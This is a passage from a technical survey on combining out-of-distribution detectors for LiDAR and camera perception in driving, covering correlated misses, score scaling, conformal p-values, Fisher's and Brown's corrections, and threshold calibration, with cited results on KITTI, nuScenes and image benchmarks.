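| Both detectors miss | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Only the first misses | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Only the second misses | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Neither misses | 64 | 72 | 80 |

The second detector catches 80% of the first one's misses if they are independent, 40% if 12 are shared, and none if they are identical. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses, then

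$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_A m_B + \rho\sqrt{m_A(1-m_A)\,m_B(1-m_B)}$$

If both detectors have a miss rate of 20%, their joint miss rate is 4% plus $\rho$ times 16%, so a joint miss rate of 12% means a correlation of 0.5.

Two detectors' misses can be correlated because some objects are hard for any detector. Say half the objects are near the car, where each detector misses 5%, and half are far away, where each misses 35%. Each detector then misses 20% overall, so if their misses were independent across all objects, both would miss the same object 4% of the time. But if their misses are independent only within each half, both miss 0.25% of the near objects and 12.25% of the far ones, or 6.25% overall. Counting misses separately by range shows that distance from the car explains the difference. This matters especially for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces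 a cloud of points. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, name the sparse and uneven points of real scans as one reason the boundary between known and unknown objects is hard to draw in 3D.

Splitting the objects into groups also leaves few in each, so the rate of joint misses within a group is uncertain. Twelve joint misses among 100 objects are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 20%. If a group has 16 objects and no joint misses, the true rate could still be as high as 17%. Twenty video frames of the same crate are not independent, so counting them as 20 objects would understate the uncertainty.

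### Paying for the extra alarms

If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of familiar objects, and do so independently, a pair that flags an object when either detector does will wrongly flag $1 - 0.99^2 = 1.99\%$. The pair should therefore be compared with a single detector whose threshold also gives 1.99% false alarms. Suppose the better detector misses 20% of unknown objects at 1% false alarms and 14% at 1.99%. If the pair misses 12%, it improves on that detector by two percentage points at the same false-alarm rate. The other six points of the drop from 20% to 12% could be gained by changing the single detector's threshold. Alternatively, the team can set each detector to 0.5% false alarms, which gives the pair just under 1%.

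False alarms can overlap too, so the pair's total false-alarm rate has to be measured. That rate may also change with the scenery. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows examples in which two scores, the largest logit and RbA, mark tree trunks in forests as unknown objects, and attributes these errors to dense geometry and cluttered backgrounds. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms in a city could give far more on a forest road.

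### An artificial example with little overlap

Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Are all outliers alike?*, tested four scores on artificial data in which two crescents of points were the known classes and three clusters were outliers. They set each score's threshold to accept 95% of points from the known classes.

| Score | Outliers caught | Clusters it failed to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, with all training data as one group | 39.09% | B and C |
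| Softmax confidence | 60.91% | A |
| Reconstruction error from each class's main directions of variation | 80.91% | C |
| Disagreement among the labels of the nearest neighbours | 15.00% | A and B |

Cluster A lies far from all the training data, B lies away from each separate class, and C lies near the border between the classes. Neighbour disagreement alone caught 15% of the outliers. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 54.09%, exactly the sum of the two separate rates. Adding reconstruction error raised it to 95.91%, and then adding softmax confidence raised it to 99.55%. The share of familiar points accepted stayed at 95%, so extra false alarms do not explain the gain.

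The clusters were chosen to show these differences, and results on real photographs were more mixed. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, a combination of four scores caught 85.90% of unfamiliar images in one network, compared with 72.89% for the Mahalanobis distance alone. With house numbers as the familiar data and ImageNet photographs as the unfamiliar data, the combination caught 98.02% and the distance alone caught 99.85%. When one detector already catches nearly everything, adding another can't improve the result much and can make it worse.

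### The KITTI study

The closest test on driving data is by Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*. They used KITTI, a driving dataset with 7,481 labelled LiDAR frames, and trained the object detector PointPillars to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists. They then inserted unknown objects from four sources into the scans:

- simulated objects from CARLA, a driving simulator;
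- real objects that KITTI marks as ignored;
- KITTI false positives, which are background objects such as potted plants, bike racks and signs that PointPillars had mistaken for pedestrians;
- unusual vehicles from the Waymo dataset, including motorcycles, scooters and diggers.

Huang and colleagues inserted each object at its original distance from the sensor but in a random direction. They kept an object only if PointPillars detected it with a confidence above 0.3, it overlapped no other object and it did not affect the predictions for existing objects. They compared softmax confidence, several uncertainty scores from Monte Carlo dropout, the Mahalanobis distance, a one-class support vector machine (which learns a boundary around familiar features) and a normalizing flow. They did not test a deep ensemble. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over three repetitions.

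| Score | CARLA | KITTI ignored | KITTI false positives | Waymo | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 96.0% | 95.6% | 82.8% | 83.2% | 90.0% |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 85.3% | 78.7% | 86.9% | 80.6% | 83.5% |
| Dropout, mutual information | 45.0% | 52.1% | 70.6% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.3% | 86.3% | 72.5% | 88.3% | 83.8% |
| One-class support vector machine | 66.5% | 67.0% | 63.2% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
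| Normalizing flow | 93.6% | 85.8% | 91.7% | 85.4% | 90.3% |

Softmax confidence and the flow performed almost equally overall, but softmax was about ten points better on the ignored objects and the flow was about nine points better on the false positives. Huang and colleagues also show individual objects that the flow caught and softmax missed, and others where the reverse happened. The two detectors therefore miss some different objects, which makes them the most promising pair in the study.

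The case for pairing the Mahalanobis distance with the flow is weaker, even though their results on the false positives differ by 19 points. Both scores used the same features, so the flow alone might work as well as the two combined. The flow had a better FPR95 (33.0% versus 43.5%) even on the Waymo vehicles, where the distance had the highest ROC area.

Mutual information did worse than chance on the CARLA objects. Predictions from the dropout runs tended to differ more on familiar objects than on these unknown ones, so the runs may have been making the same mistakes.

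These group averages cannot replace a count of the objects that both detectors miss. Two detectors that each catch 80% of bike racks could miss the same racks or different ones. Huang and colleagues left evaluating combined detectors to future work.

Their selection rule also leaves out one kind of joint miss. All the scores apply to objects that the PointPillars object detector has already found, so none of them can flag an object that PointPillars missed. If the object detector misses 10% of unknown objects, any pair of such scores will miss at least 10%. A joint-miss test for a car should also count these objects.

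### Results with real unknown objects

Inserting objects into a scan can leave traces that make them easier to detect. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) point out that an inserted object does not block the laser points behind it, and that its reflections can differ in strength from the rest of the scan. Huang and colleagues adjusted the reflection strengths, and argued that the unblocked points matter little because PointPillars had seen similar insertions in training. Kösel and colleagues avoided the problem by using rare objects already in the nuScenes driving dataset. They removed all scenes with these objects from the training data, about 35% of it, and trained another object detector, CenterPoint, on the rest.

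The flow, which had the best overall result on KITTI, came last on nuScenes. Its ROC area was 67.0%, compared with 88.9% for softmax confidence, and varied by 13 points between runs. The dataset and the object detector had also changed, so the inserted objects may not be the only reason for the change in ranking. The study did not test the Mahalanobis distance.

The separate miss rates limit what a pair could achieve, even without a count of the objects both detectors missed. When Kösel and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar objects, softmax confidence missed 44.6% of the unknown objects and the flow missed 85.9%. Both detectors must therefore have missed at least $44.6 + 85.9 - 100 = 30.5\%$ of the unknown objects, and at most 44.6%. If the misses were independent, the pair would miss 38.3% at a total false-alarm rate of up to 10%. A small network that Kösel and colleagues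 trained on artificially resized objects missed 37.0% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is better than even an independent pair would do here.

That network combines internal features with CenterPoint's outputs. It missed 39.5% with features alone. Adding the logits and predicted class reduced this to 38.0%, and then adding the predicted box's dimensions and position reduced it to 37.0%. The outputs helped, but their errors seem to overlap heavily with those of the features.

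The nuScenes data also show why step 4 matters. Of the 4,513 labelled unknown objects in the validation set, 3,332 belong to one category, things that people push or pull, and only 37 are animals. A pair of detectors could therefore miss every animal with almost no effect on its average.

The result may not hold for a different network either. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) compared the out-of-distribution detector trained on resized objects with a new one that matches LiDAR features to text descriptions of the known classes. The older method had the best FPR95 with one version of the CenterPoint object detector, but the new method did much better with another. A team that replaces its object detector should repeat the joint-miss test.

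### Where the three families tend to fail

In this table, "measured" means measured on driving data, and "argued" means that the claim rests on how the method works.

| Difficulty | Distance | Generative model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or far obstacles | Measured: interpolating PixOOD's coarse features raised AP from 92.1% to 94.8% | Measured: SynBoost's AP fell from 93.7% at 5–10 m to 53.3% at 45–50 m | Argued: members with the same resolution lose the same objects |
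| Domain shift | Measured: PixOOD's whole-image AP in India was 50.5% with local training images and 26.6% with Cityscapes | Measured: the flow on embeddings had an AP of 61.7% on familiar roads and 0.8% on varied ones | Argued: members may disagree about known classes |
| Familiar-looking unknowns (KITTI false positives) | Measured: ROC area of 72.5% for the Mahalanobis distance | Measured: ROC area of 91.7% for the flow | Measured with dropout only: ROC area of 70.6% for mutual information and 86.9% for predictive entropy |
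| Ambiguous known objects | Argued: features between two classes can lie far from both | Argued: rare appearances get a low density | Argued: indecision raises predictive entropy |

Distance scores and generative models both have trouble with small obstacles and domain shift, so these are the first places to look for shared misses and false alarms. For example, *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) lists small objects, objects that blend into the background and unfamiliar urban landscapes among the common failures of its image re-synthesis detector. The best evidence for a useful difference between the two methods is in the row on familiar-looking unknowns, but it comes from a single LiDAR study.

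### The objection that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither distance from the training features nor uncertainty about the known classes shows whether an input comes from a different distribution. They say that combining the usual detectors, which rely on these measures, cannot fix this problem.

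Their examples use photographs, not driving data. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance had an ROC area of 0.537, barely above chance. A second network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks. Uncertainty can also be high on familiar inputs, such as ImageNet photographs that show several known objects at once.

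Li and colleagues tested how much detection error comes from information missing from the features and how much from a badly chosen distance. They trained a linear classifier on features from both known and unknown images, although a real detector has no examples of the unknown ones. They call the classifier's remaining error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might reduce it further. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space raised its ROC area by more than ten percentage points on average. However, finding those directions required the unknown images, and directions chosen for one set of unknown images made detection worse on others.

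Li and colleagues directly tested whether pairing detectors helps by adding normalised Mahalanobis and softmax scores. For some networks, the sum did better than either score alone on Textures, which contains photographs of surface patterns. It had no clear advantage on iNaturalist, which contains plant and animal photographs, or on ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes absent from the training data. ViM, a more elaborate combination of features and logits, did not consistently beat the separate scores either.

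They also object to ensembles because, with unlimited training data, uncertainty about the network's parameters would disappear and the members would agree, even though unknown objects would still exist. In their experiment, more training data did make detection worse. However, they varied only the last layer on top of fixed features, so the result is weaker evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks.

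For generative models, the difficulty follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{ID})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}$$

A model of familiar data estimates only $p(x\mid \text{ID})$. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unknown values follow one around 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values gives low density to anything far from 0 in either direction, and flagging low densities gives a ROC area of about 0.86. Flagging large values instead gives about 0.92. A model centred far below 0 would also rank large values as most suspicious and so reach the higher ROC area, although it describes the familiar data very poorly.

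The same conflict appeared with real features. Li and colleagues started with the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix. As they did, the model fitted the familiar images less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet also failed badly on Textures, where it often reconstructed the unfamiliar images accurately.

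### How far the objection reaches

A detector can be useful without the general guarantee that the objection rules out. A smoke alarm detects most fires even though it only measures particles in the air. Similarly, a distance score only has to be higher for enough of the unknown objects that matter on the road. For a given set of objects, we can use the joint-miss test to check whether it is, and whether a second detector catches the rest.

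The hybrids that Li and colleagues tested also took both scores from one classifier. Its logits are computed from its features, so they cannot contain information that the features lack. A second encoder, or a re-synthesis detector that returns to the camera image, could have that information. Li and colleagues did not test either one with a distance score, so their negative results do not show whether such combinations would work. The features do sometimes contain the needed information. With the largest DINOv2 model, the linear classifier's error on ImageNet-OOD was just over 5%, although ordinary detectors did worse because they had no way to identify which feature directions to use.

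*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) also offers a theoretical reply. It proves that a detector can learn from familiar data alone if every familiar input is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every unknown one. Under this condition, the paper's general procedure reduces to accepting an input if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example and flagging it otherwise. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with $k=1$. It never accepts an unknown input, and its false alarms disappear as the number of training examples grows.

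There must be a minimum gap between familiar and unknown inputs. Without one, unknown inputs can lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones even if the two never coincide, and no finite set of examples shows where the boundary is. Even with a gap, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The gap also has to exist in the features that the detector uses. There was no such gap between cats and dogs in the features of the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks.

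## Joining the scores and setting the threshold

If two detectors miss different objects, a team can join them in four steps:

1. Bring both scores to the same resolution, so that each pixel, patch or object has one value from each detector.
2. Put the two scores on one scale.
3. Combine them into one score or one alarm.
4. Set the threshold on ordinary driving data that played no part in building either detector.

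Only a combiner that learns from examples needs unknown objects for any of this.

For step 1, Galesso and colleagues enlarge their distance grid before adding the energy score. Shrinking the finer energy score to the patch grid takes less computing but can lose small objects. If an obstacle fills a fifth of a patch, and its pixels score 1 while the rest score 0, the patch average is 0.2. Using the highest pixel score in the patch keeps the 1, but it also keeps high scores from isolated noisy pixels.

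### Putting the scores on one scale

If distances run from 0 to 20 and the other score from 0 to 1, their sum depends almost entirely on the distance. Galesso and colleagues therefore scale the distance $d$ and the energy score $s$ by their extremes on the training images:

$$\tilde d = \frac{d}{\max d_{\text{train}}}, \qquad \tilde s = \frac{s - \min s_{\text{train}}}{\max s_{\text{train}} - \min s_{\text{train}}}$$

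A single outlier among the training features can distort this scaling. Suppose ordinary distances reach 2, but the outlier has a distance of 20. A test distance of 4 then becomes 0.2 instead of 2, and ordinary distances all fall between 0 and 0.1, so they add little to the sum. A crate with a distance of 4 and a scaled energy of 0.3 totals 0.5, less than the 0.65 for an ambiguous kerb with a distance of 1 and a scaled energy of 0.6. Without the outlier, the crate would total 2.3 and the kerb 1.1.

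For DOoD, the diffusion detector, Galesso and colleagues instead subtract the training mean from each score and divide by the training standard deviation. An outlier affects the mean and standard deviation much less than it affects the maximum.

Another option is to replace each score with its rank among the scores of ordinary images kept aside for this purpose, called the calibration set. If $n$ is the number of calibration scores $s_i$, the *conformal p-value* of a new score $s$ is

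$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

A small p-value means that few ordinary inputs score as high as the new one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the formula works with any detector, however complicated, because it uses only the order of the scores.

The table shows what happens to a test distance of 4 when it is compared with an invented set of 10,000 ordinary distances that have a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a maximum of 2.

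| Scaling | Without the odd feature | With one distance of 20 added |
|---|---|---|
| Division by the maximum | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Conformal p-value | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

Standardising has a different weakness, which is that it ignores the shape of the distribution, such as a long tail or several peaks (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024, *Combine and Conquer*). If scores follow a normal distribution, only 0.13% are more than three standard deviations above the mean, but if they follow an exponential distribution, 1.8% are. Two detectors can therefore give the same standardised score to inputs that are not equally unusual.

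P-values correct for the shape of the score distribution but lose information about the largest scores. With 10,000 calibration scores that are all below 4, distances of 4 and 40 both have a p-value of 0.0001, so the detector can't rank them. A team that needs the ranking can keep the standardised score as a tie-breaker, or divide by a high percentile of the training scores, such as the 99.9th, instead of their maximum.

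The choice of scaling may matter less than these examples suggest. Dadalto and colleagues combined 14 scores on ImageNet photographs, which are not specific to driving. Averaging the scores gave a mean ROC area over eight sets of unfamiliar images of 89.1% after scaling by extremes, and 89.3% after either standardising or ranking. However, one badly scaled score has little influence on an average of 14, but it can decide the result when only two are combined.

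### Choosing a rule

How well a rule for combining the two scores works depends on how unknown objects affect each score. In the invented example below, the scores for familiar objects are independent and standard normal, and each rule's threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 5% of familiar objects. The figures show the share of unknown objects each rule catches.

| Effect of unknown objects on the two scores | Sum | Alarm from either | Alarm from both |
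|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise by 1 | 41% | 31% | 35% |
| One rises by 3, the other stays the same | 68% | 86% | 22% |
| One rises by 1, the other falls by 1 | 5% | 17% | 2% |

The sum works best when both scores respond moderately to the same objects, because two weak signals add up to a stronger one. In the last row, an example from *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022), one score rises and the other falls. The changes cancel, so the sum is no better than chance. This could happen on the road if a network labels an animal as a person with very large logits. The distance would be high, but the energy score would be lower than for an ordinary pedestrian.

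Raising an alarm when either score crosses its threshold suits detectors that catch different kinds of objects, which the joint-miss test checks. If both scaled scores share one threshold, this is the same as comparing their maximum with that threshold. Separate thresholds are more flexible because a team can give the better detector a larger share of the permitted false alarms, such as 0.8% out of 1%.

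Requiring both detectors to raise an alarm works well when they catch the same objects but have different false alarms. For example, a distance score might flag an unfamiliar road surface that an image generator repaints correctly, while the generator might repaint a familiar van badly. The rule raises no alarm in either case. However, it misses any object that either detector misses. In the earlier example of 100 objects with independent misses, it would find only 64.

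A cascade runs a fast detector on every frame and a slow one only when the fast detector's score is high. If computing the distance takes 10 milliseconds, image re-synthesis takes 500, and 5% of frames need it, the average is 35 milliseconds per frame. But the frames with a possible obstacle still take 510 milliseconds. The slow detector also can't catch an object in a frame that the fast one has passed as familiar, so the fast detector's threshold should be low enough to catch nearly every unknown object, even if that causes many false alarms.

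On the ImageNet photographs, the choice of rule made more difference than the scaling. Using ranks, Dadalto and colleagues measured a ROC area of 89.3% for the average, 88.5% for the most suspicious of the 14 scores and 86.5% for the least suspicious. The best single detector reached 88.4%, and Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, reached 89.8%. At least one single detector still beat Fisher's method on several of the eight sets, including photographs of surface textures, where the best one reached 98.4% and Fisher's method 96.4%. But the combination never did badly, whereas the best single detector changed from set to set.

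Removing the weakest detector did not always help either. The best group of four, with a ROC area of 91.4%, included one of the weakest single scores. Dadalto and colleagues found that group by testing every subset on the unfamiliar images, so a team without such images could not have chosen it.

### Learning the rule from examples

A combiner can also learn how much weight to give each score. Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues did this in *COOD* for photographs of plants and animals. They computed 19 measures for each image, including several nearest-neighbour distances, softmax confidence and the length of the feature vector. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, combined these into a single score between 0 and 1.

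The forest was trained on familiar images and on unfamiliar ones from external datasets. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images detected when the threshold rejects 1% of correctly classified familiar images.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | COOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight broad groups of organisms | ImageNet photographs without organisms | 19.3% | 85.8% |
| Norwegian vertebrates | ImageNet photographs without organisms | 55.3% | 94.6% |
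| Norwegian vertebrates | Other Norwegian organisms | 57.7% | 91.3% |
| Norwegian vertebrates | Vertebrates not found in Norway | 28.7% | 65.7% |
| iNaturalist 2018 species | ImageNet photographs without organisms | 54.3% | 83.3% |

These gains are large, but softmax confidence was not the strongest single measure. Softmax with a higher temperature did better on average, though COOD still clearly beat it. The 1% also excludes familiar images that the species classifier got wrong. With those included, COOD rejected about 4.3% of all familiar vertebrate images and softmax confidence about 3.7%. A driving team also has to decide how to treat known objects that get the wrong label. They belong with the familiar examples in training if the alarm is meant to flag only unknown objects, because alarms on them would be false, but with the unfamiliar examples if it is meant to flag any label that shouldn't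 be trusted.

The main limitation is that the results do not show how COOD would handle a kind of unfamiliar image that was absent from training. Hogeweg and colleagues appear to have used 80% of each external collection for training and the remaining 20% for testing, so the test images were new but came from the same sources as those the forest had learned to reject. Which measures mattered most also depended on the dataset. Distances weighted by the variety of classes among the neighbours contributed most for the broad groups, while softmax confidence with a higher temperature contributed most for the other two datasets.

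Dadalto and colleagues say that the lack of representative outliers is a basic problem for any combiner of this kind. In driving, the training examples would probably be objects pasted into images. A random forest could learn the mixture of scores that the pasted edges produce, and miss a real crate that has a different mixture. An ordinary random forest could also lower the combined score as the distance grows, if the training examples happen to show that pattern.

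A simpler combiner can memorise less of its training data. Logistic regression on two scores learns only two weights and a constant, and a team can forbid negative weights so that a higher distance never makes an object look more familiar. Tests of any combiner should use types of objects that were missing from its training data, preferably from another dataset. A combiner trained on crates that catches 90% of new crates but only 50% of animals has mostly learned about crates.

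### Combining p-values

Fisher's method uses the fact that p-values of familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For $K$ independent p-values, the statistic

$$F = -2\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k$$

then follows a chi-squared distribution with $2K$ degrees of freedom. *CODiT* (2022), which applies the method to out-of-distribution detection in time series, gives the combined p-value in closed form. With $t$ as the product of the p-values,

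$$p_F = t\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\frac{(-\ln t)^i}{i!}$$

Suppose the distance has a p-value of 0.04 and a second detector 0.06. Their product is 0.0024, so $F = 12.06$ on 4 degrees of freedom, and

$$p_F = 0.0024 \times (1 + 6.03) = 0.017$$

If the tests are independent, Fisher's method shows that only 1.7% of familiar inputs would get a combined result this unusual. Bonferroni's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which gives $2 \times 0.04 = 0.08$. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, only Fisher's method raises an alarm. But Bonferroni's result holds however the two tests depend on each other.

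Scores that come from the same features are rarely independent. If an ordinary patch of wet asphalt has unusual features, it will be far from the training features and have low density under a flow, and Fisher's method will count the same evidence twice. If the two scores were identical, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms would give 9.3%, and one meant to give 1% would give 3.6%. The relative error grows as the threshold becomes stricter. Separate encoders reduce the problem, but the scores still depend on the same image, so glare or motion blur can raise both.

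Brown's correction, which Dadalto and colleagues use, keeps Fisher's statistic but compares it with a stretched chi-squared distribution. The stretch $c$ and the degrees of freedom $k'$ come from the mean and variance of $F$ on familiar data:

$$c = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{2\,\mathbb{E}[F]}, \qquad k' = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[F]^2}{\operatorname{Var}(F)}$$

The more the scores rise and fall together, the larger the variance. The results below are for p-values of 0.04 and 0.06, and the correlation is between the logarithms of the two p-values.

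| Method | Combined p-value |
|---|---|
| Fisher, independent tests | 0.017 |
| Fisher with Brown's correction, correlation of 0.5 | 0.034 |
| Fisher with Brown's correction, correlation of 1 | 0.049 |
| Bonferroni | 0.08 |

Brown's correction changes the threshold but not the order of the inputs, so AP and ROC area stay the same. A benchmark that reports only those two measures cannot show whether a detector has the right correction.

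Magesh and colleagues give a rule that holds under any dependence. For two scores with p-values $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)}$ and a permitted false-alarm rate $\alpha$, it raises an alarm if

$$p_{(1)} \le \frac{\alpha}{3(1+\epsilon)} \quad\text{or}\quad p_{(2)} \le \frac{2\alpha}{3(1+\epsilon)}$$

The small number $\epsilon$ leaves a margin for chance variation in the calibration set. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\epsilon$ close to zero, the limits are 1.7% for the smaller p-value and 3.3% for the larger. Bonferroni's method requires at least one p-value of 2.5% or less. The rule is therefore stricter than Bonferroni's when only one p-value is small, and can be more lenient when both are.

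Magesh and colleagues tested a combination of Mahalanobis distances from several layers, the energy score and Gram scores, which measure unusual correlations between features, on CIFAR-10. With one network, at 10% false alarms, the Mahalanobis distance from a single late layer caught 85.5% of unfamiliar ImageNet pictures and the full combination caught 97.0%. Most of this gain came from using more layers, since the Mahalanobis distances from five layers caught 96.9% without the other scores. With another network, the combination more clearly protected against choosing a poor score. The energy score alone caught 42% to 97%, depending on the unfamiliar images, while the combination caught 95% to 98%.

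### Setting the threshold on held-out driving data

Both detectors by Galesso and colleagues scale their scores using training images. This is convenient, but it makes ordinary inputs look more familiar than they will on the road, because a stored feature has a distance of zero to itself and a generative model fits its own training data best. A threshold that flags 1% of training pixels may therefore flag several times that share in new images from the same city.

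Splitting the ordinary data by drive is safer than splitting it at random, because neighbouring frames of one drive are nearly identical and a random split could put them in different groups. One group of drives trains the detectors, another supplies the calibration scores for the p-values, and a third sets the final threshold. A fourth set, with labelled unknown objects, is for measuring misses and shouldn't influence the threshold, or the measured miss rate will be too low.

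The third group of drives also makes most corrections for dependence between the scores unnecessary. A team can compute the combined score on those drives and set the threshold at the value that only 1% of ordinary inputs exceed. The measured distribution already reflects any correlation between the scores. This works whether the combined score is a sum, a maximum, Fisher's statistic or the output of a random forest.

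The threshold also depends on whether false alarms are counted per pixel or per frame. A 1% false-alarm rate per pixel still flags thousands of pixels in an average ordinary frame. To control alarms per frame, the team can group neighbouring flagged pixels into regions, discard the smallest ones, and record the highest average score among the remaining regions in each ordinary frame. The team can then set the threshold so that, say, one in a thousand of these recorded scores exceeds it.

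The accuracy of such a threshold depends on the number of independent frames used to set it. With 9,999 frames and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the true rate will usually lie between 0.05% and 0.17%. Bates and colleagues stress that the usual guarantee for conformal p-values holds on average over possible calibration sets, while a team has only one. They therefore construct stricter p-values that are valid for a given calibration set with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. Magesh and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee through the margin $\epsilon$. Neither guarantee limits the share of unknown objects that the detector misses, because that share depends on objects nobody has seen yet.

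### One pixel from start to finish

All numbers in this example are invented. A crate lies on the road, and the car has two detectors, one based on nearest-neighbour distance and the other on image re-synthesis.

| Step | Distance | Re-synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values near the pixel | 3.4 and 2.2 in two neighbouring patches | 0.62 at the pixel |
| Value at full resolution | 2.8, halfway between the patches | 0.62 |
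| Calibration pixels with at least this score | 149 of 9,999 | 399 of 9,999 |
| Conformal p-value | 150/10,000 = 0.015 | 400/10,000 = 0.04 |

Fisher's statistic for the pixel is $-2\ln(0.015 \times 0.04) = 14.84$. If the two scores were independent, the threshold for 1% false alarms would be 13.28. They are slightly correlated, which raises the threshold to 14.2, the value that 1% of ordinary pixels exceed on the held-out drives. The pixel's statistic is still above the threshold, so the detector flags it.

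Neither detector alone would have flagged the pixel at a false-alarm rate of 1%, since both p-values are above 0.01. Flagging pixels when either detector raises an alarm, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for each, would also have missed it. The sum helps here because both detectors give the pixel a fairly low p-value. If the re-synthesis p-value had been 0.5, Fisher's statistic would have been only 9.8, and the combined detector would not have flagged the pixel.

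The flagged pixels on the crate form a region of 600 pixels with an average statistic of 15.6. Only one ordinary frame in a thousand has a region with an average above 15.0, so the car raises an alarm. If the crate had been further away and covered only 20 pixels, a minimum region size of 50 pixels would have removed the region, whatever its score.

### When conditions change

A conformal p-value is valid only while the scores of new ordinary inputs are *exchangeable* with the calibration scores, as *Conformal link prediction for false discovery rate control* (2023) explains in its review of the method. Exchangeable here means that a new ordinary score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If the calibration drives were on dry roads by day, the condition no longer holds when it starts to rain.

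Suppose ordinary scores follow a standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms. If rain raises all these scores by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 9%, and if it raises them by two, to 37%. Combining two scores does not prevent this when rain raises both.

Changed conditions can also lower the scores. Fog may blur an obstacle until its features resemble plain road, so the detector raises fewer alarms and misses more objects. This failure is harder to notice because nothing seems wrong from inside the car.

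Dadalto and colleagues look for both kinds of change by comparing a window of recent scores with 1,000 reference scores from ordinary data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \sup_s \left|\hat F_{\text{recent}}(s) - \hat F_{\text{reference}}(s)\right|$$

In the rain example, a rise of one standard deviation produces a gap of about 0.38. With 64 independent recent scores, chance produces a gap above 0.18 only about 5% of the time, so the test would usually detect the rain. With eight scores, that 5% limit rises to about 0.48, and the test would often miss the rain.

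On ImageNet, eight images per window were enough to separate windows of only unfamiliar images from ordinary windows, but those images were independent of each other. A camera records 64 frames of nearly the same scene in a few seconds. The window should therefore take one frame every few seconds, which delays the warning. A change in the weather affects every frame in the window, but a single crate changes only a few and so hardly affects the test.

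Dadalto and colleagues also added increasing amounts of blur, noise and other corruption to a stream of images and measured how closely each score followed the classifier's hidden accuracy. The average correlation was 0.96 for both Fisher's method and plain softmax confidence, and 0.81 for the Mahalanobis distance. A monitor for changed conditions may therefore not need a combined score.

Combining the p-values of all patches in a frame with Fisher's method gives too many false alarms. Bates and colleagues show that this happens even if the patches are independent, because every p-value depends on the same calibration set. With three times as many test points as calibration points, a test meant to give 5% false alarms gives about 20%. Neighbouring patches also resemble each other, which makes the error worse. The team can avoid this by computing one number per frame, such as the median patch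 score, and ranking it against the same number from held-out frames.

Once the monitor detects a change, the car needs a threshold that fits the new conditions. The team can prepare separate calibration sets for day, night, rain and snow, and use the clock, headlights and wipers to choose between them. For conditions without a calibration set, the p-values have no guarantee, and the car should treat the detector as unreliable. Adjusting the threshold automatically to follow recent scores is riskier. If a dirty lens slowly raises every score, the threshold will rise too, and an obstacle that would have caused an alarm in the morning may not cause one in the afternoon.

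## What combined detectors have achieved on driving data

An experiment can show what a second score adds to a distance only if it reports results for the distance alone, the other score alone, and the two combined, using the same network and images. Few published driving experiments do this. The clearest one combines a nearest-neighbour distance with the energy score. Other detectors combine a distance with generative components, but their benchmark results cover only the complete system. The most direct test of combining a distance with a reconstruction model uses small photographs rather than street scenes.

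### Distance plus energy

Galesso and colleagues tested the energy score, the nearest-neighbour distance and their sum with four encoders on RoadAnomaly and StreetHazards. They scaled both scores before adding them and did not train on outliers.

| Encoder | Test set | AP, energy | AP, distance | AP, sum | FPR95, energy | FPR95, distance | FPR95, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | RoadAnomaly | 28.6% | 27.8% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 54.7% | 42.1% |
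| ResNet50 | StreetHazards | 23.9% | 15.3% | 25.1% | 19.3% | 25.9% | 14.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | RoadAnomaly | 40.0% | 40.9% | 46.7% | 59.4% | 40.0% | 41.7% |
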